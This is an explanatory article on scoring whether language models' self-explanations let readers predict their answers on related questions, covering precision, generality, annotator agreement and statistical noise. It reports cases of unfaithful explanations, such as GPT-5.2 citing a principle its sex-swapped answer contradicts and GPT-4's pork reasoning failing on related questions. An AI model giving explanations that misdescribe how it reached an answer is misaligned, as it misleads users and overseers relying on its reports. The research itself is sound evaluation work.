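# Precision and Generality: Scoring Whether an Explanation Lets People Predict a Language Model

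## Why explanations are tested on inputs other than the one explained

Counterfactual simulatability tests whether someone who has read a large language model's explanation of its own answer can predict how the model will answer other, related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to explanations in free-form language. It scores explanations on precision, which is how often the reader's predictions match the model's answers, and generality, which is how varied the questions are on which the explanation allows a prediction.

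The *target model* is the model whose answers somebody wants to predict, and the *explained input* is the question for which it gave an answer and explained it. A *counterfactual* is a different but related question for which the reader has not yet seen the model's answer. The *simulator* is the person or other language model that reads the explanation and makes the predictions.

Self-explanations come in two forms. In a chain of thought, the target model writes out its reasoning first, then answers with that reasoning as part of its input. In a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first and then writes a justification. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, made much the same distinction among earlier and smaller models, between "reasoning" and "rationalizing" ones. There is some reason to expect more from a chain of thought, because it can influence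 the answer, though it need not, while a justification written afterwards cannot. Chen and colleagues expected this too, but found no clear difference in precision between the two.

### What a reader does with an explanation

People who use a system form a rough picture of it. Psychologists call this a mental model, which *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) defines as a simplified representation that people use to process new information and make predictions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) observed how people form mental models. They hired online workers to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI system called Marvin, which made its mistakes on one particular kind of object. Workers earned four cents for accepting good advice and lost sixteen for accepting bad advice. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first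 learned to override it on small red circles, kept losing money on small blue ones, and realized that colour was irrelevant only after several more mistakes. Bansal and colleagues call the worker's early mental model over-fitted. An over-generalized one would have led the worker to distrust Marvin on every small shape.

That worker could learn only from outcomes. People also generalize from outcomes with language models. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people who have seen a model get something right or wrong judge where else it will succeed. More capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the cases people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. A one-sentence explanation about small circles would have spared the assembly-line worker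 most of the losses, provided it was true of Marvin.

A hiring case on Chen and colleagues' conference poster shows why explanations need testing on other inputs. A model rejects a 28-year-old woman with limited Python and Java who has applied for an entry-level software job. Both "the candidate has limited proficiency" and "the candidate is female" would account for the rejection, so this decision alone can't distinguish them. They predict different decisions only for other applicants, such as a woman who programs well or a man who doesn't.

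### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

An explanation can be good in several ways, and the literature has often failed to distinguish them. The most visible is *plausibility*. For Chen and colleagues, an explanation is plausible if people find it factually correct and logically coherent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. These definitions aren't quite the same, since a false explanation can be convincing, but under either one a person can judge plausibility just by reading the explanation.

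*Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. People can't judge this by reading the explanation because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need one. They worry about explanations that are highly plausible but not very faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the forecast. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly either, so they rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

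*Simulatability* is how well a reader can predict the model's outputs from the explanation. Chen and colleagues treat it as a special case of faithfulness. Earlier researchers had usually measured faithfulness by checking whether a trained program could predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and simulatability adds the requirement that the predictor be human. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also allows language models as judges. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, the numbers that determine everything it does. The weights are a perfectly faithful explanation, because running them reproduces every answer, but they are useless to a person reading them.

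The nesting seems to hold only if prediction is the measure of faithfulness. On Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an explanation could help its reader while misdescribing the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, though the highlighted tokens played no special part in the model's reasoning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) claim only that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. Even this assumes that the observer can understand the explanation, which would not be true of the model's weights. The converse doesn't follow. Successful prediction is some evidence of faithfulness, but the evidence is weaker the easier it would have been to predict the answers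 by other means.

In practice, an explanation can be plausible without being simulatable. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent, and its background facts are right. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked that question.

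To see how general the mismatch was, Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of four explanations of each question, then compared the ratings with precision. The correlation was 0.012. Different raters' plausibility judgments correlated at 0.388, so noisy ratings cannot be the whole reason. The target models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but the same kind of failure occurs in later ones. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which carrying straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It answered that it would carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When they swapped the sexes, so that swerving would kill the men, its answer was to swerve.

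### Answer leakage

Explanations are tested on other inputs because they tend to contain the answer for the input they explain. Several earlier studies tested simulatability by showing somebody the explained input and the explanation, hiding the answer, and asking for a guess. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a monkey would outlive a human being on average. The explanation gives the two lifespans, 20 and 80 years, and concludes, "Thus, a monkey would not outlive a human being on average." A simulator could score full marks on this test by reading only the last line of the explanation.

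Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and it can happen even when the explanation doesn't state the answer outright. One of their multiple-choice questions asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation is that if you run too hard, you are likely to be exhausted. Anyone can pick "exhaustion" from that sentence without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues used a language model as the simulator and estimated that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one standard collection and about 97% in another.

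Hase and colleagues do not conclude that explanations are bad if they leak the model's answer. A good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious, so removing every leak would presumably remove many good reasons too. The problem is the test, because a high score may mean that the simulator copied the answer from the explanation, or that the question was so easy that the simulator could have guessed the model's answer without it. Hase and colleagues kept the explained input and corrected the score for both effects. The other remedy is to ask about a different input.

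Chen and colleagues add a practical reason to test explanations on other inputs. If an explanation helps only with its own input, a person who wants to understand the model has to read a new explanation for every input, which is tedious. That person also has little to predict, because each explanation normally comes with the model's answer.

### The move to counterfactuals

The idea is older than conversational language models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized researchers for judging explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments with people instead. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, a person gets an input, its output and an explanation, and says what change to the input would produce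 some other output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second task by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the model's output on the edited version. This is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. They also kept explained items out of the forward test and measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations. People could take a shortcut by repeating the model's original answer for the edited input, so Hase and Bansal chose edits that left the output unchanged exactly half the time.

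The explanations came from algorithms and included lists of influential words, and the models classified film reviews and income records. More than 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates showed only two clear effects. A method that assigns weights to input features raised the students' accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, and a method that shows a similar known case raised it by about 9.5 points on edited inputs. The estimates were uncertain enough that the other methods may also have helped a little. Students' ratings of the explanations did not detectably predict whether they would answer correctly, which is another reason not to judge an explanation by asking people what they think of it.

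One of the failures shows a gap in the design. A model had classed a review as positive, and the explanation gave only one condition, that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited review said "teary" instead. The explanation did not cover that case, but people had to guess because Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input. Hase and Bansal had a good reason for this rule, which was to stop very specific explanations from scoring well by applying to almost nothing. Chen and colleagues dropped the rule and let the simulator abstain. They call a counterfactual *simulatable* if the explanation supports a definite prediction about it, and they count only simulatable counterfactuals towards precision.

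Researchers still test explanations with counterfactuals. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do so in *Would this change your answer?* because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

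### Eagles and penguins

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. A model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The eagle question can't test this explanation, because the explanation already reveals the answer. "Can penguins fly?" can test it, because a reader who applies the explanation to penguins, which are birds, expects the model to answer "yes" again.

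If the target model answers "yes", the prediction was right and the explanation was informative about the model. If it answers "no", the explanation misled the reader. Penguins can't fly, but that doesn't affect the score. Chen and colleagues instruct simulators to follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, such as whether a penguin is a bird.

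Suppose the model had explained only that eagles have strong wings and can fly. A reader's predictions about golden eagles and sea eagles would probably all be correct, but the reader would have learned nothing about penguins or sparrows. Judged only on whether predictions are correct, this explanation could score higher than "all birds can fly", which leads to wrong predictions about flightless species but lets the reader make correct ones about many other birds. Explanations therefore need a score for generality as well as one for precision. One score might have been enough if precise explanations also tended to be general, but in Chen and colleagues' data the correlation between the two was close to zero.

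### The procedure in five steps

The Casablanca question can serve to show the order of work.

1. **Answer and explain.** The target model answers the explained input and gives its explanation, before or after the answer. Here it answers "yes" and cites the rarity of pork.
2. **Generate counterfactuals.** A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions, for instance about pork belly, pepperoni pizza and cafés in Casablanca. Chen and colleagues used ten per explanation for yes-or-no questions like this one.
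3. **Predict or abstain.** The simulator sees the explained input, the answer and the explanation, and predicts the target model's answer to each counterfactual. For pork belly the prediction is "yes, hard to find". An explanation about pork settles nothing about cafés, so there the simulator abstains.
4. **Obtain the real answers.** The target model answers the counterfactuals itself. On pork belly, GPT-4 answered "no".
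5. **Score.** Researchers drop the counterfactuals on which the simulator abstained. The share of correct predictions among the rest is the precision, and the variety of those same questions gives the generality.

Later researchers have changed individual steps. Mayne and colleagues take their counterfactuals from real datasets instead of having a model write them. A heart patient's counterfactual, for example, is another patient in the dataset who differs in at most two features. They also run the third step twice, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does the same. The simulator predicts first from the original question and answer alone, then again with the explanation added.

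## Precision: whether predictions match the model's answers

Chen and colleagues build the simulator's option to abstain into their notation. Let $M$ be the target model, $x$ the explained input, $o_x$ the model's answer and $e_x$ its explanation. Someone who has read all three has some idea of how $M$ behaves, which they write as a function:

$$h_{x,e_x,o_x}: X \to O \cup \{\bot\}$$

$X$ is the set of possible inputs and $O$ is the set of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". For a counterfactual $x'$, the function returns the answer that the reader expects from $M$, or $\bot$ if the reader cannot infer one. The function is usually shortened to $h_{e_x}$, although the reader sees the question and answer as well as the explanation.

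Now let $C$ be the set of counterfactuals that a language model has written for this explanation, and let $C^*$ be the simulatable ones, for which $h_{e_x}(x') \neq \bot$. Precision is then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of } x' \text{ in } C^* \text{ with } h_{e_x}(x') = o_{x'}}{|C^*|}$$

Here $o_{x'}$ is the target model's actual answer to $x'$, so the numerator counts the correct predictions. The denominator, $|C^*|$, is the number of simulatable counterfactuals, which is also the number of predictions. If the simulator abstains on everything, the denominator is zero and the explanation's precision is undefined.

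Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three counterfactuals to the BLT question, which GPT-4 had answered by pointing to the rarity of pork.

| Counterfactual (all about Casablanca) | Simulator's prediction | GPT-4's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly? | yes | no | 0 |
| Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza? | yes | no | 0 |
| Is it easy to find a café? | cannot infer | not needed | left out |

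$C$ has three members and $C^*$ has two, so the precision is (0 + 0)/2 = 0. If GPT-4 had answered "yes" about the pizza, the precision would have been 1/2. The café question doesn't affect the score, whatever GPT-4 would have answered.

### What counts as a prediction

The pizza prediction depends on the fact that pepperoni usually contains pork, which the explanation doesn't mention. A reader who thought of halal beef pepperoni might reasonably have abstained. If simulators used their own judgment in such cases, the score would depend heavily on who they were. Chen and colleagues therefore adopted two rules.

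Under the entailment rule, a prediction counts only if the question, answer and explanation together entail it. Suppose a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. Pigs are omnivores, so the explanation entails "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" If the model had instead explained that omnivores can eat meat, the explanation wouldn't entail an answer to that question, and the simulator should abstain.

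The case that prompted this rule is harder. The explanation compares the lifespans of monkeys and people, and the counterfactual is "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some annotators considered the counterfactual simulatable because the explanation shows that the model answers such questions by comparing lifespans. Others objected that the explanation doesn't give lifespans for turtles or sharks.

The entailment rule may not settle this. If the explanation commits the model to a general method, anybody can look up the two lifespans and finish the inference, but if it commits the model only to two numbers about monkeys and people, nothing follows about turtles. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to judge whether the explanation "directly helps" with the new question, which is a bit more definite than the entailment rule but also looser. In the worked example, a model explains that Olympus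 Mons, at about 22 kilometres, would stick out of the Mariana Trench, which is about 11 kilometres deep. This directly helps with a question about the Japan Trench because it gives the mountain's height. An explanation that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar does not directly help with a question about palm trees there, even though the topic is similar. By that standard the turtle question probably fails, since neither animal appears in the explanation.

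The depth of the Japan Trench is still missing, so the common-knowledge rule applies. Annotators filled such gaps with true facts, which they assumed the model also knew, and could use a search engine to find them. Here they would find a depth of about 8 kilometres and predict "yes". But any claim in the explanation takes priority over the true facts, however absurd it is. In one demonstration, a model explains that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so could not easily defeat a male macaque. The simulator should then predict that the model will answer "no" when asked whether an elephant can defeat a tiger.

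Chen and colleagues acknowledge that precision can fall even when a model's answer doesn't contradict its explanation. For example, a target model that wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores could answer "no" to the chopsticks question, and the mismatch would lower the explanation's precision. They accept this drawback because testing the model on every missing fact would be slow and difficult.

Mayne and colleagues consider this drawback too serious. They take an example from the prompt Chen's team used to generate counterfactuals. A model has explained that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the two would not balance on a scale. The counterfactual asks whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The expected prediction is "yes", because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram, but the simulator has to supply that weight. If the target model uses a different weight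 for the bill, the prediction fails even though the model compares weights exactly as it explained. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the question primarily tests whether the model's world knowledge is consistent, and they keep their own counterfactuals close to the explained input partly for this reason.

The objection seems right about the cause of such an error. It applies equally to the Japan Trench, which Chen's team used as a model case. But a reader who relies on an explanation can't see the model's stock of facts either, and will form the wrong expectation whatever caused the error. So precision measures how well an explanation predicts the model's answers when combined with ordinary knowledge. Two models could describe their reasoning equally honestly, and the better-informed one would still score higher, because its unstated facts would match the simulator's more often.

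### Two tasks, three annotators and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues applied the score to two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of factual reasoning, such as whether a pear would sink in water. Each item in Stanford Human Preference (SHP) is a post with two candidate responses, and the model picks the more helpful one. A reward model does this job by scoring responses. Developers train other models on those scores, so a hidden bias in the reward model can spread to those models.

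GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each explained their answers, both before and after giving them. They also wrote the counterfactuals, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for SHP. The researchers hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers at roughly $18 an hour to make the predictions. Applicants had to answer at least nine of eleven questions correctly on a qualifying exam. Three workers judged each counterfactual, and on SHP they could abstain by marking both responses as equally likely to be chosen.

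Even with an exam and two rules, the workers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa between humans was 0.504 on StrategyQA and 0.265 on SHP. If there were three equally common labels, $p_e$ would be one third. Two annotators would then agree on about 67% of counterfactuals with a kappa of 0.504, and on about 51% with a kappa of 0.265.

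Disagreement about whether to abstain can alter a score as much as disagreement about the answer, because it changes how many predictions are counted. If an explanation has six undisputed counterfactuals and five are predicted correctly, its precision is 83%. Two more counterfactuals like the turtle question could change that. Precision stays at 83% if a strict simulator abstains on both, but if a generous one predicts both, it rises to 88% when both predictions are right and falls to 63% when both are wrong.

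Chen and colleagues also tried language models as simulators, since human judgments are slow and expensive. On StrategyQA and SHP, GPT-3.5 agreed poorly with the human annotators, with kappas of 0.339 and 0.058. GPT-4 reached 0.486 and 0.296, agreeing with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers used GPT-4 as the simulator for SHP and kept human simulators for StrategyQA.

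On SHP, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that its judgments were less noisy. They may be right, since a simulator that always gave the majority view would produce this pattern. But 0.296 is low agreement, and the precision figures for SHP depend on GPT-4's judgments on a task that people interpret differently. When GPT-4 is also the target model, the simulator and target may favor the same responses.

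They offer one more piece of evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people. Across 1,532 counterfactuals, GPT-4 agreed with people more where people agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.398. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when three annotators split two to one, a simulator can agree with at most two of them, so its agreement must be lower than on a unanimous item where it matches all three.

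A later comparison is less encouraging. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers on StrategyQA and compared their predictions with those of language-model judges. When explanations were shown, the volunteers' and judges' predictions matched 59% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The volunteers could not abstain, which must have added a lot of random guessing. Even so, the result is a reason to check a model simulator against people on each new set-up.

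### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

These are the average precisions, in per cent, that Chen and colleagues reported in 2024.

| Target model and kind of explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9 | 91.5 |

The researchers describe the precision as low. On StrategyQA, where questions have only two possible answers, readers who were confident enough to predict were wrong about one time in five. How bad this is depends on how often the same readers would have been right without the explanation, which the study did not measure.

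GPT-4's precision was 5.5 points higher than GPT-3.5's on StrategyQA and 6.5 points higher on SHP, and both differences were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn against crediting this to scale, since the two models may differ in many other ways. For example, GPT-4 probably had more of the missing facts right, which could raise its precision under the common-knowledge rule.

The order of answer and explanation made little difference. The paper's text reports chain of thought as 1.2 points ahead on StrategyQA and 1.3 behind on SHP, but the table shows it behind on StrategyQA and ahead on SHP. The discrepancy matters little, since gaps of that size in opposite directions are weak evidence for either format.

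Precision was higher on SHP, even though it was the harder task. Averaged over the four kinds of explanation, the models picked the right response on 66.7% of SHP items and answered 75.9% of StrategyQA questions correctly, yet precision was 89.0 on SHP and 79.8 on StrategyQA. Chen and colleagues conjecture that precision has more to do with how complicated the model's decision process is than with how often the model is right. A simple rule, such as preferring detailed responses, can be easy to predict even when it leads to bad choices.

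Their demonstrations suggest another, more mundane reason. In one, the model prefers a response about baking with blueberries because it gives specific instructions. The counterfactual is about printing a design on a T-shirt. One response explains how to do it with heat transfer vinyl, and the other suggests looking for videos on YouTube. Most people would guess the model's choice without reading the blueberry example. If many of the generated pairs were this easy to predict, high precision on SHP is only weak evidence about the explanations.

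### Two comparisons with known differences

A precision score should at least separate good explanations from terrible ones. To check this, Chen and colleagues took StrategyQA questions that a model normally answers correctly and forced it to write a post-hoc explanation for the opposite answer. On these questions, normal explanations had a precision of 83.4, and forced explanations had a precision of 38.2.

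The forced score is well below 50, the score random guessing would get. This makes sense because an explanation for a wrong answer has to contain a false claim or a bad inference. The simulator follows that explanation, but the target model answers the counterfactual from its stored knowledge.

The check shows that precision can detect an explanation that conflicts with the model's behaviour, but it is an easy test. The model normally got these questions right, so the normal explanations supported true answers and the forced ones supported false answers. A plain fact-check would also have separated them. The forced comparison doesn't test whether precision can distinguish two factually sound explanations when only one of them describes the model.

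The other comparison replaces the target model with a person. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to write explanations for StrategyQA questions, had GPT-4 generate counterfactuals from them, and had the same annotators answer those counterfactuals. The simulator's predictions matched the annotators' answers 91.5% of the time, compared with a score of 82.8 for GPT-4's explanations on the same questions. This comparison appears in the 2024 conference version but not in the July 2023 version.

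The human score is a useful practical ceiling. Even when people explained themselves to other people, about one prediction in twelve was a mismatch, so a model shouldn't be expected to score 100 under these rules. The 8.7-point gap may well mean that people describe their reasoning more accurately than GPT-4 did. But the common-knowledge rule also favours people, because a simulator who fills gaps with ordinary human knowledge is more likely to match another human. An annotator who had just written that pigs are omnivores would also presumably remember it a few minutes later.

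### Results since 2024

The closest later counterpart to precision is "selective accuracy" in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which is accuracy on the questions where a judge made a guess. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4's explanations on StrategyQA scored between 81% and 89%, depending on the type of counterfactual. These scores are close to the 2024 figures, but they are for the same older target model.

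Precision also depends on the type of counterfactual. GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought explanations scored 79% when the counterfactuals replaced a word such as "all" with a weaker or stronger one like "some", but 59% when they changed a background assumption of the question to reverse its answer. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and its counterfactual supposed that somebody had first modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of pins. The target model, the explained questions and the judge were the same in both cases. So a precision figure means little without a description of the questions behind it, and a difference of a few points between two studies may come entirely from how they wrote their counterfactuals.

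For newer target models, Mayne and colleagues report how often an explanation led all five of their simulators to the wrong prediction. This happened on 7.7% of counterfactuals for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. These figures aren't comparable with one minus precision, because the simulators had to predict every time and a case counted only if all of them were wrong. But they show that explanations from models much stronger than GPT-4 can still mislead all five simulators.

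### How noisy a single score is

The precisions above are averages over many explanations. The score of a single explanation is far less reliable because it is computed from only a few questions.

Suppose an explanation has a true precision of 80%. In other words, if the generator kept writing counterfactuals indefinitely, predictions would match on 80% of the simulatable ones. On StrategyQA, simulators made a prediction on 58.7% of the counterfactuals, so ten counterfactuals yield about six predictions. If $p$ is the true precision, the standard error of the measured one is:

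$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{|C^*|}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{6}} \approx 0.163$$

That is about 16 percentage points. With six predictions, the score can take only seven values, from 0 to 100 in steps of nearly 17. By luck alone, this explanation would score 100 about 26% of the time and 50 or less about 10% of the time.

Comparing two explanations is even less reliable, because both scores are noisy. With six predictions each, an explanation with a true precision of 70% would tie with one at 90% about 20% of the time and beat it about 10% of the time, even though that gap is large by the standards of the 2024 results. To bring a score's standard error down to 5 points at a true precision of 80%, a researcher would need 64 simulatable counterfactuals, and would have to generate about 109 to get them.

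The real noise is probably greater than this. The formula treats the counterfactuals as independent draws, but a generator may write several similar questions, such as one about pork belly and another about pork chops. Six similar questions carry less information than six unrelated ones. Simulators also disagree, as the kappas show, and the target model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B and found that even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would sometimes be wrong.

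Averaging over 400 explanations shrinks the 16 points of sampling error by a factor of 20, to about 0.8 points, although real differences between explanations add some uncertainty. The 5.5-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is therefore believable. But a score of 83 rather than 67 doesn't show that one explanation is better than another, because the difference is only one question.

### What noise does to the plausibility result

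The same noise affects how to read the correlation of 0.012 between precision and plausibility. Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation for each question, across the four combinations of model and format, and then averaged the results. A rank-based (Spearman) version was 0.021.

In the July 2023 version, Chen and colleagues wrote that annotation noise in precision or plausibility could not explain such a weak relationship. In the conference version, they make this claim only about plausibility. The narrower claim is safer because agreement between plausibility raters does not measure how noisy the precision scores are.

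A standard correction gives an idea of the size of the problem. Noise shrinks an observed correlation roughly like this:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{precision}} \times R_{\text{plausibility}}}$$

Each $R$ is a reliability, the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences. The correlation of 0.388 between annotators is a reasonable estimate of the reliability of a single plausibility rating. Estimating the reliability of precision requires an assumption, here that the true precisions of a question's four explanations have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their variance is then 100, and sampling noise adds about 16.3 squared, or 267, so the reliability is 100/367, or about 0.27. Multiplying this by 0.388 and taking the square root gives about 0.33.

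So the observed correlation would be about a third of the true one. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.2, which is far above what the study found, but a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as less than 0.07. A correlation calculated from only four points varies widely, and even the average over 400 questions has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. The study could therefore easily have missed a real but modest tendency for plausible explanations to be more precise. The correlation would shrink more if the four explanations differed less than assumed here, and less if several plausibility ratings were averaged for each explanation.

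For the plausibility ratings, annotators judged whether an explanation justified the *correct* answer to the question. An explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks deserves a poor rating on that scale, though it may perfectly predict the answers of a model that makes the same mistake. Two explanations that a casual reader finds equally convincing could get very different ratings if one of them argued for a wrong answer.

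Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise. The data support this cautious wording, since they make a strong link between approval and precision unlikely, at least for these two models on StrategyQA, but don't rule out a weak one. The near-zero correlation between precision and generality needs the same allowance for noise because it relies on the same few predictions per explanation. With 64 simulatable counterfactuals per explanation instead of six, the noise variance in the example above would fall from 267 to 25, and about 80% of the variation in precision would be real.

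## Generality: how varied the covered inputs are

More predictions per explanation would make precision less noisy, but they wouldn't show whether the explanation helps with more than a handful of near-identical questions. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is how much the simulatable counterfactuals differ from one another. In their example, "Humans do not consume meat" supports predictions about a wider variety of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it should have higher generality.

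Let $c_1, \dots, c_m$ be the simulatable counterfactuals, which make up the set $C^*$, and let $\alpha(c_i, c_j)$ be the similarity between two of them. Generality is one minus the average similarity:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha(c_i, c_j)$$

The sum includes each pair in both orders, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. Generality is close to 0 when the questions are all nearly identical and 1 when no two have anything in common. The target model's answers don't appear in the formula, so an explanation can be very general and still lead to wrong predictions every time.

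### Three questions about birds

Jaccard similarity is the easiest similarity measure to work out by hand. It is the number of distinct words that two questions share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two questions combined. Stopwords, which are common words such as "can" and "a", are not counted.

Suppose a model explains that all birds can fly, and the simulator predicts the model's answers to "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can an ostrich fly over a fence?"

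| Pair | Shared words | All words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguins and sparrows | fly | penguins, sparrows, fly | 1/3 |
| penguins and ostrich | fly | penguins, ostrich, fly, fence | 1/4 |
| sparrows and ostrich | fly | sparrows, ostrich, fly, fence | 1/4 |

The average similarity is 0.278, so generality is 0.722. If the model had explained only that eagles have strong wings and can fly, the simulatable questions might have been about golden eagles, sea eagles and bald eagles. Each pair would then share two words out of four, giving a generality of 0.5, so the narrow explanation would correctly score lower than the broad one.

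### Word sequences and sentence meanings

Chen and colleagues also use two other similarity measures. One, BLEU, comes from machine translation, where it compares a translation with a reference. It calculates what proportion of the sequences of one, two, three and four words in one text also occur in the other, then combines the four proportions by multiplying them. In its standard form, BLEU is zero if any of these proportions is zero, for example when the texts share no four-word sequence. Many programs adjust the calculation to avoid this for short texts.

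For cosine similarity, a sentence encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train the encoder so that sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two questions, their similarity is:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

These measures can give opposite results. "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and "Can sharks outlive turtles?" contain the same words, so their Jaccard similarity is 1, but they share no two-word sequence, so their unsmoothed BLEU is 0. A sentence encoder would probably rate them as very similar, since both compare the lifespans of the same two animals. BLEU seems the least accurate here, because anyone who can answer one question can answer the other.

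Jaccard similarity works badly on paraphrases. "Can penguins fly?" and "Are penguins capable of flight?" share only the word "penguins", so their similarity is 1/4. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can pilots fly?" get 1/3, so the question about pilots scores as more similar to the original than the paraphrase does.

The same problem occurs with generated sentences. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compare two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes different situations, including a walk without the dog, and the other consists of near-identical paraphrases. A diversity score based on BLEU was higher for the paraphrases (0.593 against 0.486). The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set, was lower for the paraphrases when calculated from embeddings (1.916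 against 2.689).

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes an earlier test in which crowd workers wrote sets of sentences. Every set had varied wording, but only some also had varied content. Measures based on word sequences gave both kinds nearly maximal scores. Measures based on embeddings distinguished the two kinds better, though not as well as human raters did.

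This evidence favours cosine similarity, though how strongly depends on the kind of text. Zhang and colleagues found word-based measures fairly reliable on well-written sentences but much worse on nonsensical or scrambled ones. GPT-4's counterfactuals are at least grammatical, but a generator that rephrases the same question several times could still raise a BLEU or Jaccard score without testing anything new.

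### The diversity figures from 2024

Chen and colleagues used generality to compare ways of generating counterfactuals. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over both target models and both explanation formats. The simulatable share is the fraction of generated counterfactuals that are simulatable, $|C^*|/|C|$.

| Task and generator | BLEU | Cosine | Jaccard | Simulatable share |
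|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | 24.6 | 61.0 | 62.7 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 56.1 |
| StrategyQA, both mixed | 72.9 | 29.6 | 66.2 | 58.7 |
| StrategyQA, Polyjuice | 43.6 | 15.1 | 33.6 | 55.9 |
| SHP, both mixed | 93.0 | 65.3 | 90.0 | 78.5 |

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5's simulatable share as 52.7% in the July 2023 version, but the published 62.7% fits the other figures better. If the mixture contains questions from both models, its share should lie between theirs. The mixture's share is 58.7%, which lies between the other model's 56.1% and 62.7% but is higher than both 56.1% and 52.7%.

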